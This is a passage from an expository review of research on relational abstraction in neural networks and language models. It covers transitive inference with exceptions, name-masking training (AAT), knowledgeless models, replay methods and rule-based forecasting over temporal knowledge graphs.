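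In the other version, the order was new in every problem. The network received all the neighbouring pairs and had to answer a question about one of them. It learned to find the relevant pair and copy the answer. When Geerts and colleagues asked it about items that were not neighbours, it failed unless the question involved the top or bottom item, which can be recognised without working out the order. The network did learn to make transitive inferences when its training included questions about distant pairs, or when it was first trained to fit straight-line relationships to numbers.

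Both strategies fit the training data perfectly, because the training questions are about neighbouring items and require no inference. Likewise, the memoriser and the rule learner both fit their data perfectly while Ana keeps her job. Geerts and colleagues also tested seven large language models with orderings in the prompt. All but the smallest did better when asked to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle. The difference was largest when the ordering contradicted real-world knowledge, for example by placing a goldfish above a whale. A model may therefore be able to use a relation but not do so by default when new facts appear in its input.

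### Relational attention in a language model

Text is harder than these puzzles because the identity of each word matters as well as its relations to the others. A language model that received only comparisons would not know which words to produce. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, therefore added a relational channel to a transformer without removing the ordinary one. In a standard transformer, each word collects information from earlier words through a set of attention heads. Each head gives the word at position i

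Σ aᵢⱼ · v(xⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is the weight on word j and v(xⱼ) is information about that word. In the fullest version of relational attention, a head instead provides

Σ aᵢⱼ · [r(xᵢ, xⱼ) + sᵢⱼ]

where r(xᵢ, xⱼ) compares the two words and sᵢⱼ is a symbol that identifies the source, for example by its distance from the current word. (The formulas leave out some learned scaling.) A simpler version sends only the symbol.

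The study, from September 2026, trained many such models on 10 million words of English, a small amount by current standards. It compared them with standard transformers on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge. The best model with relational heads scored 70.66 percent, and the best standard transformer scored 68.16 percent. The gains were largest for structural matters such as subject–verb agreement, as one would expect if the relational heads capture structure. Each model had 12 heads, and accuracy tended to fall as the share of relational heads rose, although average accuracy was highest with an even split.

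The 2.5-point advantage is much smaller than the gap of more than 30 points on the identity rules. It may not come entirely from relational attention, because the two kinds of model also differed in other parts of their design and in their starting weights. Earlier work found a small improvement in predicting web text with models of about 350 million parameters, and a smaller one with larger models. For language, the evidence therefore supports some built-in separation of relations from objects, but the benefit is far smaller than in tasks that involve only relations.

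### When a rule has an exception

All of these tests use a fixed world. The images are new, but the ABA pattern means the same thing throughout, so the results show that a relation can transfer to new objects, not that a learner can adapt to change. (Rahmati and colleagues designed Abstraction-Augmented Training, their name-masking method, for changing data.) In a data stream, the first sign that a relation has changed is usually a single case that breaks it. A learner should remember that case without changing its other inferences, at least until more evidence arrives.

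A strict relational bottleneck makes exceptions difficult to handle. If head office takes over only the Lisbon budget, the correct answer depends on which office is involved, and the bottleneck is designed to remove that information. Webb, Frankland and colleagues suggest that a looser bottleneck, which lets some information about the objects through, might better match human reasoning. A system with explicit symbolic rules can store an exception separately from its rule, but a neural network usually has to store both in the same weights.

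Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied how a network learns a relation apart from the things it relates, using a task called transitive inference with exceptions. In a league of nine teams, for example, the learner is told that team 1 beats team 2, team 2 beats team 3, and so on down to team 9. It is also told that team 6 beats team 4. Teams 4, 5 and 6 now form a loop, like rock, paper and scissors, so no ranking fits all three results.

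The task tests whether the learner can remember the results it was given, including those in the loop, and make two kinds of inference. The first is within the top group (teams 1 to 3) or the bottom group (teams 7 to 9), such as that team 1 beats team 3. The second is across the loop, such as that team 3 beats team 7. This second kind assumes that the loop doesn't change the order of the teams on either side of it. Cheng and Lippl checked this assumption on poker hands, where the relation "is more likely to win against" also contains loops, and found that it usually gave the right answer.

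### The theorem

Their theorem concerns kernel ridge regression, a simple model of neural network learning. The network represents each pair of teams with a fixed set of features and learns only how much weight to give each feature. It chooses the weights w that minimize

Σ (f(x) − y)² + (1/c)‖w‖²

The sum covers the training pairs, f(x) is the network's output for a pair, and y is +1 if the first team wins and −1 if it loses. The second term, L2 regularization, penalizes large weights. A larger c weakens this penalty.

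The result depends on only two numbers. One is c̃, which is c divided by a constant that sets the scale of the features. The other, α, measures how far the network represents a pair as a unit of its own instead of as a combination of two teams:

α = 1 − 2(κₒ − κ_d)/(κₛ − κ_d)

Each κ measures the similarity between the representations of two pairs. For κₛ the pairs are identical, for κₒ they share one team in the same position, and for κ_d they have no team in common. α is 0 if sharing one team gives half the similarity of sharing both, which means the representation only combines information about the separate teams, and 1 if sharing one team makes no difference, which means every pair has a separate entry, as in a lookup table. A simple network with one layer of standard units (ReLUs) has an α of about 0.15.

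In words, the theorem states that the network gives every team a rank and compares the ranks, but for pairs it was trained on, it also uses a memory of the correct answer. In symbols, where rⱼ is the rank of team j (higher is better), its output for team j against team k is

new pair: f = rⱼ − rₖ
training pair: f = m·y + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ)

with

m = α/(α + 1/c̃)

A positive output means team j wins. The memorisation weight m determines how much of the answer to a training pair comes from memory. It is the same for every training pair, so the network does not store the exception separately. The exception also changes the ranks.

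Consider α = 0 first. Then m is 0 and the network has only its ranks. To get the loop right, it would need team 4 above team 5, team 5 above team 6, and team 6 above team 4, which is impossible. With a very weak penalty, the best compromise gives all three teams the same rank:

3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3

The network has learned the relation and makes correct inferences everywhere outside the loop. However, it cannot retain the exception, and it outputs 0 for all three results inside the loop.

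With α = 0.15 and c̃ = 10, the weight is m = 0.15/(0.15 + 0.1) = 0.6. Solving for the ranks puts team 4 at about −0.21, team 5 at 0 and team 6 at 0.21. The output for team 6 against team 4 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.41 ≈ 0.76, which is correct. The ranks now put team 5 above team 4, contrary to the training result, but the memory term is larger, so the output for team 4 against team 5 is still correct at 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.21 ≈ 0.52. As c̃ grows without limit, 1/c̃ approaches 0 and m approaches 1. In that limit, the network reproduces every training result exactly for any α above 0.

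### Where generalisation fails

The ranks inside the loop come out in reverse order, which distorts the ranks outside it. The table shows this effect for the nine-team league and includes a case with a stronger penalty.

| α | c̃ | m | Rank of team 3 | Rank of team 7 | Output for team 3 against team 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | very large | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.15 | very large | 1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
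| 0.15 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

In the last row, the network reproduces all nine results it was given, including the exception, but predicts that team 7 beats team 3. For this league, the network gets this pair wrong whenever 3α + 2/c̃ is greater than 1, which at α = 0.15 means any c̃ below about 3.6. When c̃ is about 1 or less, it also gets the results for team 4 against team 5 and team 5 against team 6 wrong. With no penalty, it gets team 7 against team 3 wrong only if α is above one third. Inferences within the top group or within the bottom group are always correct if α is less than 1. The network never gets the order wrong when there is no exception, so a single contrary result is enough to cause the errors.

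The cause is a trade-off between two costs. Large ranks require large weights, and so does memorising pairs. The total cost is proportional to

(2/(1 − α))·Σ rⱼ² + (1/α)·Σ tⱼₖ²

where tⱼₖ is the part of the output for a pair that comes from memory. When α is small, memory is expensive, so the network keeps the ranks in the loop nearly level and has little to correct. When α is larger, memory is cheap and ranks are expensive. The network then moves the top group down towards zero and the bottom group up towards zero, and uses memory to correct the errors that this causes on the training pairs. It has no such correction for pairs it was not trained on. Longer top and bottom groups make inferences across the loop much harder, whereas a longer loop has a weaker effect.

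The penalty on large weights usually improves a model's predictions on data like its training data, but here it worsens inferences across the loop. Developers use similar penalties to limit forgetting in learners that keep training, and Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularization reduces plasticity loss. These penalties could therefore also make a network more likely to draw wrong conclusions from an exception.

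The ranks also determine how far the network extends the exception to other pairs. With α = 0, it still predicts that team 3 beats team 6. With α = 0.15 and no penalty, team 6 has a rank of 0.19 and team 3 has 0.15, so the network predicts that team 6 would beat team 3. This is a good inference if team 6 really improved, but not if its win was a fluke. The learner in the theorem cannot tell which happened, and the representation and the penalty fix its response in advance.

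### Exceptions in fine-tuned language models

Cheng and Lippl then tested whether language models behave as the theorem predicts. They fine-tuned (trained further on new data) four small models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands was likely to win. They repeated the experiment with 100 random orderings for real teams, 100 for invented teams and 50 for each version of the poker task, one of which reversed the correct answers.

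When there was no exception, the models generally worked out the order of items they had not seen together. When there was one, they were still mostly above chance within the top and bottom groups. On the loop and on inferences across it, some models did well, but others scored below 50 percent, which means they repeatedly made the same wrong inference instead of guessing. Adding teams to the top and bottom groups lowered performance more than lengthening the loop did, as the theorem predicts.

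The closest match to the theory came from training only the last layer of a model and varying the penalty. As the penalty increased, accuracy on team 3 against team 7 eventually fell below chance, while accuracy on team 1 against team 3 declined but never fell below chance. Within the loop, the models lost the results for neighbouring teams faster than the exception itself. The theory did less well with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model through a small number of added parameters. LoRA gave much worse results on this task, and changing the number of added parameters did not have the same effect as changing the penalty. The theorem also assumes that the network knows nothing about the items beforehand, but language models already know something about poker.

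In all of these experiments, the exception was in the training data from the start and stayed true. Cheng and Lippl mention a study of people by Graham and Spitzer (2025) in which the whole ranking changed partway through, but that ranking had no exceptions before or after the change. They leave combining exceptions with a changing ranking to future work. One such case would be a learner that sees team 6 beat team 4 once and has to decide, as more results come in, whether to remember an upset or revise the ranking.

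## Training language models on abstracted examples

Rahmati and colleagues' method, Abstraction-Augmented Training (AAT), gives a language model each training example twice, once as written and once with the names masked. It leaves the network unchanged, whereas a relational bottleneck keeps information about entities away from part of the network. They tested AAT on streams of text whose subject matter changes over time, so their study is the most direct test so far of whether relational abstraction helps a language model that keeps learning.

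### An example and its masked copy

AAT handles each new example in four steps:

1. It takes the example as written: "Ana runs the Lisbon office. Ana signs the Lisbon budget."
2. It makes a copy with placeholders instead of names: "X runs the Y office. X signs the Y budget."
3. The model computes a loss on each version, which measures how badly it predicted each word from the words before it.
4. The model updates its weights to reduce a weighted average of the two losses.

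The weighted average is

loss = (1 − α) · L(example) + α · L(masked copy)

With α = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and with α = 1 the model never trains on a name. The model repeats steps 3 and 4 up to five times on the same examples before moving on. This relaxes the rule that an online learner sees each data point once, but the learner stores nothing from one batch to the next. The best results came with α = 0.5 and five repeats.

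### Why masking might reduce interference

The theoretical case for AAT concerns the gradient, which determines how each example changes the weights. Suppose the gradient from an example is the sum of a structural part s, which depends on the relations, and an entity part e, which depends on the names. The masked copy has no names, so its gradient is s alone. The gradient of the combined loss is then

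(1 − α)(s + e) + αs = s + (1 − α)e

The structural part keeps its full size, while the entity part scales by 1 − α. The entity part's variance scales by (1 − α)², so at α = 0.5 it falls to a quarter of its original value.

Suppose that for a single weight, s is always 1, while e is +3 for some names and −3 for others. Ordinary fine-tuning then pushes the weight by 4 or −2, and AAT pushes it by 2.5 or −0.5. The average push is 1 in both cases, but the variance is 9 with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.25 with AAT. Updates from different examples therefore conflict less with AAT, which should reduce forgetting if such conflicts cause it.

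The derivation assumes that the two parts add up and that masking removes e without changing s. This would hold for a model that keeps separate weights for entities and relations and adds their contributions. It doesn't hold for a transformer, which uses the same weights for names and relations and in which every word affects how the network processes the words after it. Replacing "Ana" with a placeholder changes the network's internal response to "runs" and "signs", so the structural part of the gradient is different in the masked copy. For real language models, the argument gives a reason to try AAT but doesn't guarantee that the variance falls by this much.

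Even where the assumption holds, the model needs the entity part to learn that Ana, and nobody else, runs the Lisbon office. At α = 0.5, AAT halves that signal, much as a lower learning rate for names would. Marek and colleagues found that lower learning rates also reduce forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning, but require many more training steps. Some of AAT's benefit could come from this effect. Rahmati and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, so their experiments do not separate this effect from that of abstraction. The local repeats partly make up for the weaker signal, and they helped most with facts that the training text stated directly.

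To check the theory, Rahmati and colleagues measured the loss at many weight settings around the path from the start of training to the end. With AAT, the variance of the loss was 17 percent lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, though the average loss was 2.6 percent higher. This shows a smoother loss surface, but the derivation is about how much the gradient varies from one example to the next, which this test does not measure.

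### Relational cycles and proverbs

Rahmati and colleagues built two benchmarks. One, the Relational Cycle Benchmark, contains 1,245 instances of 51 typologies, or patterns of relations, from eight domains such as genealogy, professions and sports. Each instance is a short text about real people, places or works. The model trains on the relations that the text states and is tested on a held-out relation that closes a loop with them, which gives the benchmark its name.

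In one instance, the text states that Ljubljana is in Slovenia and that the Academy of Theatre, Radio, Film and Television is in Ljubljana. It also states that Polde Bibič studied at the academy and works for the University of Ljubljana. The held-out relation is that the university is based in Slovenia. Altogether there are 2,730 stated relations and 1,245 held-out ones.

The Narrative Abstraction Benchmark tests a looser kind of abstraction, in which a proverb takes the place of the masked copy. Rahmati and colleagues started with an existing collection of 250 proverbs, each with ten short stories, and used a language model to write 15 more stories per proverb. Following structure-mapping theory, they instructed the model to give each new story the proverb's pattern of cause and effect but none of its objects.

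The test gives the model the start of a story and compares the probabilities it assigns to two endings. In a story for "Procrastination is the thief of time", a young man puts off a 20-minute oil change and six months later is stuck at the roadside with a ruined engine. In the ending that fits the proverb, he loses more than 29 hours to the delay. In the other, he borrows a friend's car and gets the engine fixed quickly. Both follow naturally from the story, so a model should do better than chance only if it has picked up the moral. The model trains on 90 percent of the stories for each proverb, and the rest are held out.

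### Results on stated and held-out relations

The main comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning and with experience replay from a buffer of 100 stored examples. The buffer uses reservoir sampling, so every example seen so far is equally likely to be in it. At each step, replay trains the model on as many stored examples as new ones, so replay, like AAT, processes about twice as much text per step as ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows results at the end of the stream for two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM-1.7B, with five local repeats for replay. All figures are percentages, and forgetting measures how much accuracy on earlier material the model lost during the stream.

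| Model and method | Accuracy, held-out relations | Accuracy, stated relations | Forgetting, held-out | Forgetting, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 40.32 | 53.30 | 7.07 | 7.67 |
| Qwen, replay | 38.35 | 55.15 | 6.26 | 6.35 |
| Qwen, AAT | 40.86 | 54.52 | 6.43 | 6.79 |
| SmolLM, fine-tuning | 55.65 | 70.98 | 3.00 | 1.58 |
| SmolLM, replay | 63.71 | 71.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| SmolLM, AAT | 65.59 | 72.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

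On held-out relations, Qwen scored half a percentage point higher with AAT than with fine-tuning, a difference of about seven relations out of 1,245. Replay did better than AAT on stated relations and worse on held-out ones, with slightly less forgetting on both. These results are consistent with replay strengthening memory of instances and masking strengthening relations, but the differences are small.

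With AAT, SmolLM gained about ten points on held-out relations, or 124 relations, and its forgetting on them fell by 80 percent. Replay achieved about four fifths of that gain, although its buffer contains only examples from the stream, with all their names left in and without the held-out relations. A model can therefore improve a great deal on held-out relations without training on abstractions. One possible reason is that both methods protected what SmolLM already knew. AAT's advantage over replay was the remaining 1.9 points, or 23 relations.

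The order of the data affected the results more than the choice of method did. When Rahmati and colleagues ran the stream in three random orders, accuracy on held-out relations averaged 36.5 percent for fine-tuning (standard deviation 3.8 points), 37.8 percent for replay (0.6 points) and 37.6 percent for AAT (3.2 points). Replay was therefore about as accurate as AAT on average and much more consistent. These accuracies are in Qwen's range, and Qwen's half-point gain is far too small to distinguish from the variation between orders. SmolLM's ten-point gain is harder to dismiss, but if its results depend on order as strongly as Qwen's, a single run leaves considerable doubt about the size of the gain.

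The local repeats also had a larger effect than masking. With a buffer of 100 examples, increasing the repeats from one to five raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 45.5 to 49.9 percent. AAT's overall accuracy was 50.3 percent. Comparisons between AAT and other methods should therefore use the same number of repeats.

### How much to leave out

Rahmati and colleagues also varied the abstraction. In one version, they replaced each name with a category such as "city" or "person" instead of a plain mask. In another, they paired each example with a random collection of masked sentences containing the same number of relations. The table gives Qwen's average accuracy during training.

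| Second text in each pair | Held-out relations | Stated relations |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 41.94 | 54.87 |
| Random masked sentences | 38.98 | 47.56 |
| Same text with categories | 40.59 | 54.03 |
| Same text with masks | 42.20 | 55.68 |

The random sentences lowered accuracy on stated relations by seven points and increased forgetting, so adding text without names can't by itself explain AAT's results. The masked relations have to fit with each other and with the example they accompany.

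More surprisingly, accuracy was lower with categories than with no abstraction at all. Knowing that X is a person and Y a city should make a relation easier to learn, because a useful rule often depends on such types. For example, a person can run an office but a city can't. Rahmati and colleagues conclude that a good abstraction removes as much instance-specific information as possible while keeping the relations intact. The ranking of categories below masks is less certain than the failure of random sentences, because the differences are one or two points and data order has a strong effect.

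Too much weight on the masked copies also hurt performance. Values of α below 0.5 helped mainly with held-out relations, 0.5 helped with both kinds, and higher values made both worse. Many instances of a typology have the same masked copy, so a high α makes the model train repeatedly on the same few sentences and learn less about the individual cases.

AAT made almost no difference on the narratives. With α reduced to 0.15 and no extra repeats, AAT reached 61.2 percent accuracy on held-out stories, compared with 60.9 percent for fine-tuning and 59.7 percent for replay. If a tenth of the 6,250 stories were held out, AAT's lead over fine-tuning is about two stories. Replay was more accurate on the stories used in training, at 89.4 percent against 86.8 percent for AAT, but led to more forgetting on held-out ones. Since guessing would give 50 percent, none of the methods taught the model to apply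 a proverb reliably to a new story.

### Recall or inference

A correct answer about a held-out relation suggests that the model inferred the relation only if it follows from the text. In about 40 percent of the typologies, it does not. These typologies supply 565 of the 1,245 instances, including 300 of the 500 in genealogy and 75 of the 100 in science. In one instance, the text describes the dance film *Closing time*, with Mette Ingvartsen in the cast, and the held-out relation is that Ingvartsen's field of work is dance. That is a reasonable guess, but it does not follow from the text, because a dance film can also employ actors who do no other work in dance.

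The Ljubljana example has a similar gap. Bibič's employer need not be in the same country as the academy where he studied. A reader would place the University of Ljubljana in Slovenia because of its name, which the masked copy removes. In such cases, masking hides the information that determines the answer and strengthens an unreliable pattern.

The model may also have learned the answers in earlier training. Rahmati and colleagues list scores for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. These scores were apparently measured before any training on the benchmarks, since those on the narratives are close to chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already got 34.7 percent of the held-out relations and 47.0 percent of the stated ones right, and fine-tuning added about six points to each. The 7-billion-parameter model got 43.6 and 60.6 percent, more than the smaller model reached after training with any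 of the methods. On this benchmark, knowledge from earlier training evidently contributes more to the scores than what the model learns from the stream. Using invented people and places would prevent this kind of recall.

Another difficulty is that the scoring counts an answer as correct if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. A model can pass by becoming more confident in general, even if it gives a wrong answer a higher probability. This may be why the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored only 30.2 percent on held-out relations, less than the model half its size. The narrative benchmark avoids this problem by comparing two endings directly, and AAT's advantage nearly disappears there.

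The training text also never shows the inference. It states only the relations from which the held-out one might follow, and the model has to draw the conclusion itself. In the Lisbon example, the model would read about who runs each office and which budget belongs to it, but never about anyone signing. Masked copies of such text can at most help the model apply a rule it already knows, such as that two people with the same mother are siblings, so they can't teach it the budget rule.

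### A stream in which every fact stays true

The benchmarks change over time because their domains change. Forgetting rises sharply when a new domain arrives and then levels off, and AAT reduces the rise. But no fact in the stream replaces another, and the final score counts every relation as true, whether it appeared early or late. The drift is virtual, since only the inputs change. The study is evidence that masking can reduce interference between domains, but it does not show whether a model trained this way would detect that Ben has replaced Ana, or update the facts that follow from his appointment.

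Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, studied how language models learn facts that change. They generated biographies of 25,000 invented people, covering the years 2000 to 2024. Birthdays and birthplaces stayed the same, universities and fields of study changed a few times, and employers changed more often. They trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records in random order. The models trained in chronological order knew the most recent facts well but did poorly on earlier years, while those trained in random order did well on all years.

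By the standard of the Relational Cycle Benchmark, the chronological models forgot too much. But they needed 27 to 58 percent fewer training steps to take in a new fact. With 110 million parameters, for instance, a chronological model took 51 steps to correct a person's latest record, and a shuffled one took 88. Zhao and Zhu explain the difference with a formula for the number of steps:

steps ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g‖)

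D is how far the model's preference for the old answer has to move, η is the learning rate, A is a constant fitted once for all models, and ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient from the new fact, added up over all the weights. The chronological model started with a gap 1.27 times as large as the shuffled model's, but its gradient was 2.82 times as large, so it closed the gap sooner.

This result makes low forgetting a less reliable measure of success, since forgetting Ana's term in Lisbon matters only if someone asks about the past. It also raises a question about AAT, which shrinks the entity part of the gradient. When Ben replaces Ana, that part contains nearly everything the model has to learn from the announcement. Under plain gradient descent and the assumptions of the variance argument, each step of AAT with α = 0.5 would move the model half as far towards Ben's name as a step of ordinary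 fine-tuning. AAT could therefore reduce forgetting and also make the model slower to correct a fact. Neither study tests whether it does both.

In a direct test, researchers would include the replacement in the training stream and, after the announcement about Ben, ask the model who runs the Lisbon office, who signs its budget, and who runs the offices where nothing has changed. A model that has learned the budget rule should answer that Ben signs the Lisbon budget, even if it was never trained on an example of him signing anything. Researchers could then change the rule itself, for example by having head office sign some of the budgets, and measure how many examples of these signatures the model needs before its answers change. No one appears to have independently replicated AAT so far, with or without such changes.

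### Training with no names at all

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on text in which a program had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. This is the extreme case of masking, with α = 1 from the start of training. When someone uses the model, the program masks the question and any accompanying documents in the same way, then puts the names back into the answer.

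As intended, the models learned hardly any facts about particular entities. A 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM trained on 10 billion tokens of masked text answered 2.1 percent of questions on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, without documents to consult. A model trained on the original text answered 27.3 percent. But the masked model made better use of documents. With passages from a Wikipedia search, it scored 44.9 percent on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, compared with 35.7 percent for the ordinary model. It also declined to answer more often, and it kept its lead when the search missed the right passage. Both random masking and shuffling the names in the training text produced only slight gains, so the benefit seems to depend on replacing names consistently.

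Part of the advantage may come from masking making the task easier. After masking, the answer to many questions is one of a few placeholders in the passage, whereas an ordinary model can answer with any name it has read. Cohen and colleagues also trained every model further on each test's own examples, and did not test how the models would respond to a fact that had changed. The design does suit changing facts, because a model that has never learned who runs the Lisbon office has no outdated name to correct. Only the document it consults has to be up to date, though the model cannot answer without that document.

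Rahmati and colleagues could identify the entities in their texts from a list of relations. Cohen and colleagues worked with ordinary text and relied on a program that recognises names, which missed 10 to 13 percent of them. The program also gave "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders because it did not link names for the same person. For relational learning, this error is worse than a missed name. If a text calls the manager "Ana" in one sentence and "Ms Silva" in the next, the masked copy describes two people, one who runs the office and another who signs the budget, and the rule connecting the two roles is lost. Descriptions such as "the 44th president" can also reveal who an entity is.

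### Stronger forms of replay

AAT needs no stored examples, which Rahmati and colleagues present as its main advantage over replay. But the comparison depends on how many examples the replay buffer holds. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that learns from the structure of objects. The classifier was more accurate than simple replay when the buffer held 8 examples and at every other size below 80. At 80, replay was more accurate and retained about as much. The paper argues that a learner with a buffer that large mostly trains on stored data and is no longer really learning from the stream.

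That objection matters when memory is scarce or privacy rules forbid keeping data. Otherwise, a user cares only about the result. The buffer of 100 examples in the comparison with AAT could hold 8 percent of the relational stream, and all 1,245 short texts would fit easily on any computer. For Qwen, a buffer of 100 was no better overall than one of 50, so a larger one might not have helped. But Rahmati and colleagues used a simple form of replay that draws on the buffer at every step once the buffer is full. Newer methods control replay more carefully. *FOREVER* (2026), for example, schedules it according to how far the model's weights have moved, on the theory that a model forgets in proportion to how much it has changed, not to the time elapsed.

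*Beyond Retention* (2026) reports that heavy replay improved earlier skills in general language tasks but severely harmed performance in writing code, where a small error can make the whole answer useless. AAT has not been tested in this way. Code would be an interesting test because a program depends much more on its structure than on the names of its variables.

Language models can also do without a buffer by generating their own replay data. Marek and colleagues, whose small model retained arithmetic and sorting in this way, also tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. They had it generate text from only the marker that opens a document, then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A penalty kept its predictions on the generated text close to those of the original model. This almost eliminated the loss of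 general knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning caused. The method needs a copy of the old model or of the text it generated, but it stores no past examples. Nobody has compared it with AAT, which also works without stored examples.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the benefit of replay to last longer than that of regularization. It analyses a single-layer transformer that learns facts in the form of triples, first from one body of text and then from another. The weights move towards an end point that depends on how often words and answers occur together in the current data. Regularization, which penalises changes to the weights, slows this movement but doesn't change the end point, so the model still forgets the old facts, only more slowly. Replay changes the end point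 because it changes the data, and even a small share of old examples preserves much of the earlier knowledge. Wang and colleagues confirmed both predictions in language models with many layers.

AAT falls between these two cases. Its masked copies change the data, so it can change what the model converges to for relations that recur across domains. But the copies contain no names from earlier domains, so nothing in the training data preserves what the model learned about particular people there. If the theory carries over, AAT would only delay the loss of those facts. The relational stream, with 1,245 short texts, may have been too brief to show this.

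Wang and colleagues used their analysis to design a replay method called STOC. It finds the fragments of the new text that most influence the model's answers, prompts the old model with them, and uses the continuations as replay data. Because these prompts share words with the new text, the replayed facts tend to be those that training on the new text would otherwise disturb.

That is also a danger when facts change. Given an announcement about the Lisbon office, the old model will readily generate sentences in which Ana runs it and signs its budget, and the new model will train on those sentences alongside the announcement about Ben. A penalty that holds predictions close to the old model's has the same effect. These methods protect old knowledge whether or not it is still true. A learner could avoid this by replaying masked sentences, which stay correct when Ben takes over, instead of the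 originals. Rahmati and colleagues describe abstraction and replay as complementary, but their experiments use one or the other.

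## Explicit rules and knowledge graphs that change over time

A language model keeps facts and relations in the same weights, so it is hard to tell whether a correct answer came from a rule or from memory. A program with explicitly written rules is easier to study, because researchers can remove one kind of rule and see how much its score falls. They have done this with programs that forecast dated facts. Other researchers give explicit rules to agents that plan, and let the agents repair those rules when the world changes.

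### Forecasting facts with dates

A temporal knowledge graph is a collection of dated triples, such as (Ana, runs, Lisbon office, 2025). In the forecasting task, a program receives every fact up to some date and then a later fact with one entity missing, such as (?, runs, Lisbon office, 2026). It scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer and ranks them. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over all questions of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. If the correct answers to three questions rank first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.53, or 53 on the percentage scale that most papers use.

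*History Repeats Itself* (Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the task with the footballer Marta. The graph records her clubs from 2001 to 2009, and the task is to predict where she will play in 2010. One way to rank the clubs is to number the years from 1 and divide the number of her latest season at each club by 10. Another is to use each club's share of her nine seasons.

| Club | Seasons | Score by recency | Score by frequency |
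|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Sol | 2009 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Umeå IK | 2005–2008 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Santa Cruz | 2003–2004 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Vasco da Gama | 2001–2002 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

Marta's most recent club is the better guess here, since players usually stay where they are. But the Los Angeles club folded and she joined FC Gold Pride, which no ranking of her old clubs could have predicted.

### Predicting that history repeats

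Gastinger and colleagues turned these two scores into a simple forecasting program, the recurrency baseline. It gives a candidate answer a weight for every past date k on which the same fact held:

weight = 2^(−λ(t − k))

where t is the date in the question. With λ = 0 the program only counts occurrences. With λ = 1 or more, the latest occurrence outweighs all earlier ones together. Bayern Munich won five of the nine German league titles from 2001 to 2009, but Wolfsburg won the last. As a share of the total weight, Bayern leads by 0.56 to 0.11 with λ = 0, and Wolfsburg leads by 0.50 to 0.35 with λ = 1. Frequency suits titles and recency suits contracts, so the program chooses a separate λ for each relation by testing a few values on held-out data. For subjects without a history, it falls back on how often each answer has occurred with that relation for anyone. It has no other training.

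The researchers compared it with 11 published methods, most of them neural networks, on five datasets. ICEWS14, ICEWS18 and GDELT contain political events from the news, and YAGO and WIKI contain general facts by year. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | Test facts that held at any earlier time | Test facts that held one step earlier | Baseline MRR | Best MRR of the 11 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
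| GDELT | 64.9 | 2.2 | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| YAGO | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.9 | 89.2 |
| WIKI | 87.0 | 85.6 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| ICEWS14 | 52.4 | 10.5 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| ICEWS18 | 50.4 | 10.8 | 28.7 | 33.7 |

The baseline came first on GDELT and YAGO and third on WIKI, but most of the methods beat it on the two ICEWS datasets. Its success on YAGO is weak evidence that it can forecast change, because the dataset repeats a lasting fact once for every year in which it holds. A five-year contract becomes five facts, and copying the previous year's fact predicts four of them. If an office changes its manager every ten years, a program that always repeats last year's answer is right 90 percent of the time but wrong in every year when the manager changes.

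More surprisingly, the neural methods failed to learn even this. In 149 YAGO questions, the method xERTE predicted an answer that had never occurred instead of the previous year's correct answer. In 147 of these, it predicted the entity already named in the question, for example that John was married to John. Another method, TimeTraveler, predicted that a football ground was a player for Derby County.

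### CountTRuCoLa's four kinds of rule

*CountTRuCoLa* (Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2025) extends the baseline into a program that learns four kinds of rules, which differ in how many names they contain.

| Kind | Example | Names in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| xy-rule | If x runs office y, x will sign for y | None |
| c-rule | If x was born in Amsterdam, x will study at the University of Amsterdam | Amsterdam, the university |
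| z-rule | Whoever eats something will eat pizza | Pizza |
| f-rule | If Kim eats something, it will be pizza | Kim, pizza |

An f-rule is close to a memorised instance, and an xy-rule is a relational abstraction. Repetition ("if x runs y, x will run y") is also an xy-rule, since it holds for any names, but it only predicts the same relation again. The rule from "runs" to "signs" predicts one relation from another, and it applies to Ben as soon as the graph contains his appointment. Each rule has at most one condition, so the program cannot express a rule that first looks up which budget belongs to which office.

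The graph does not state that Ana has left, so the program needs some way to stop predicting her. It does this by lowering its confidence in a rule as the supporting fact gets older. If the latest supporting fact is d steps old, the recency part of the confidence is

f = α · (2^(−λ(d − 1)) + φ)/(1 + φ)

Here α is the confidence after one step, λ sets how fast it falls, and φ sets how much remains in the long run. With α = 0.6, λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 after one step and 0.35 after three, and it never falls below 0.1. A second part depends on n, the number of supporting facts in the last W steps:

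g = ρ · n/W + κ/d, limited to between −γ and γ

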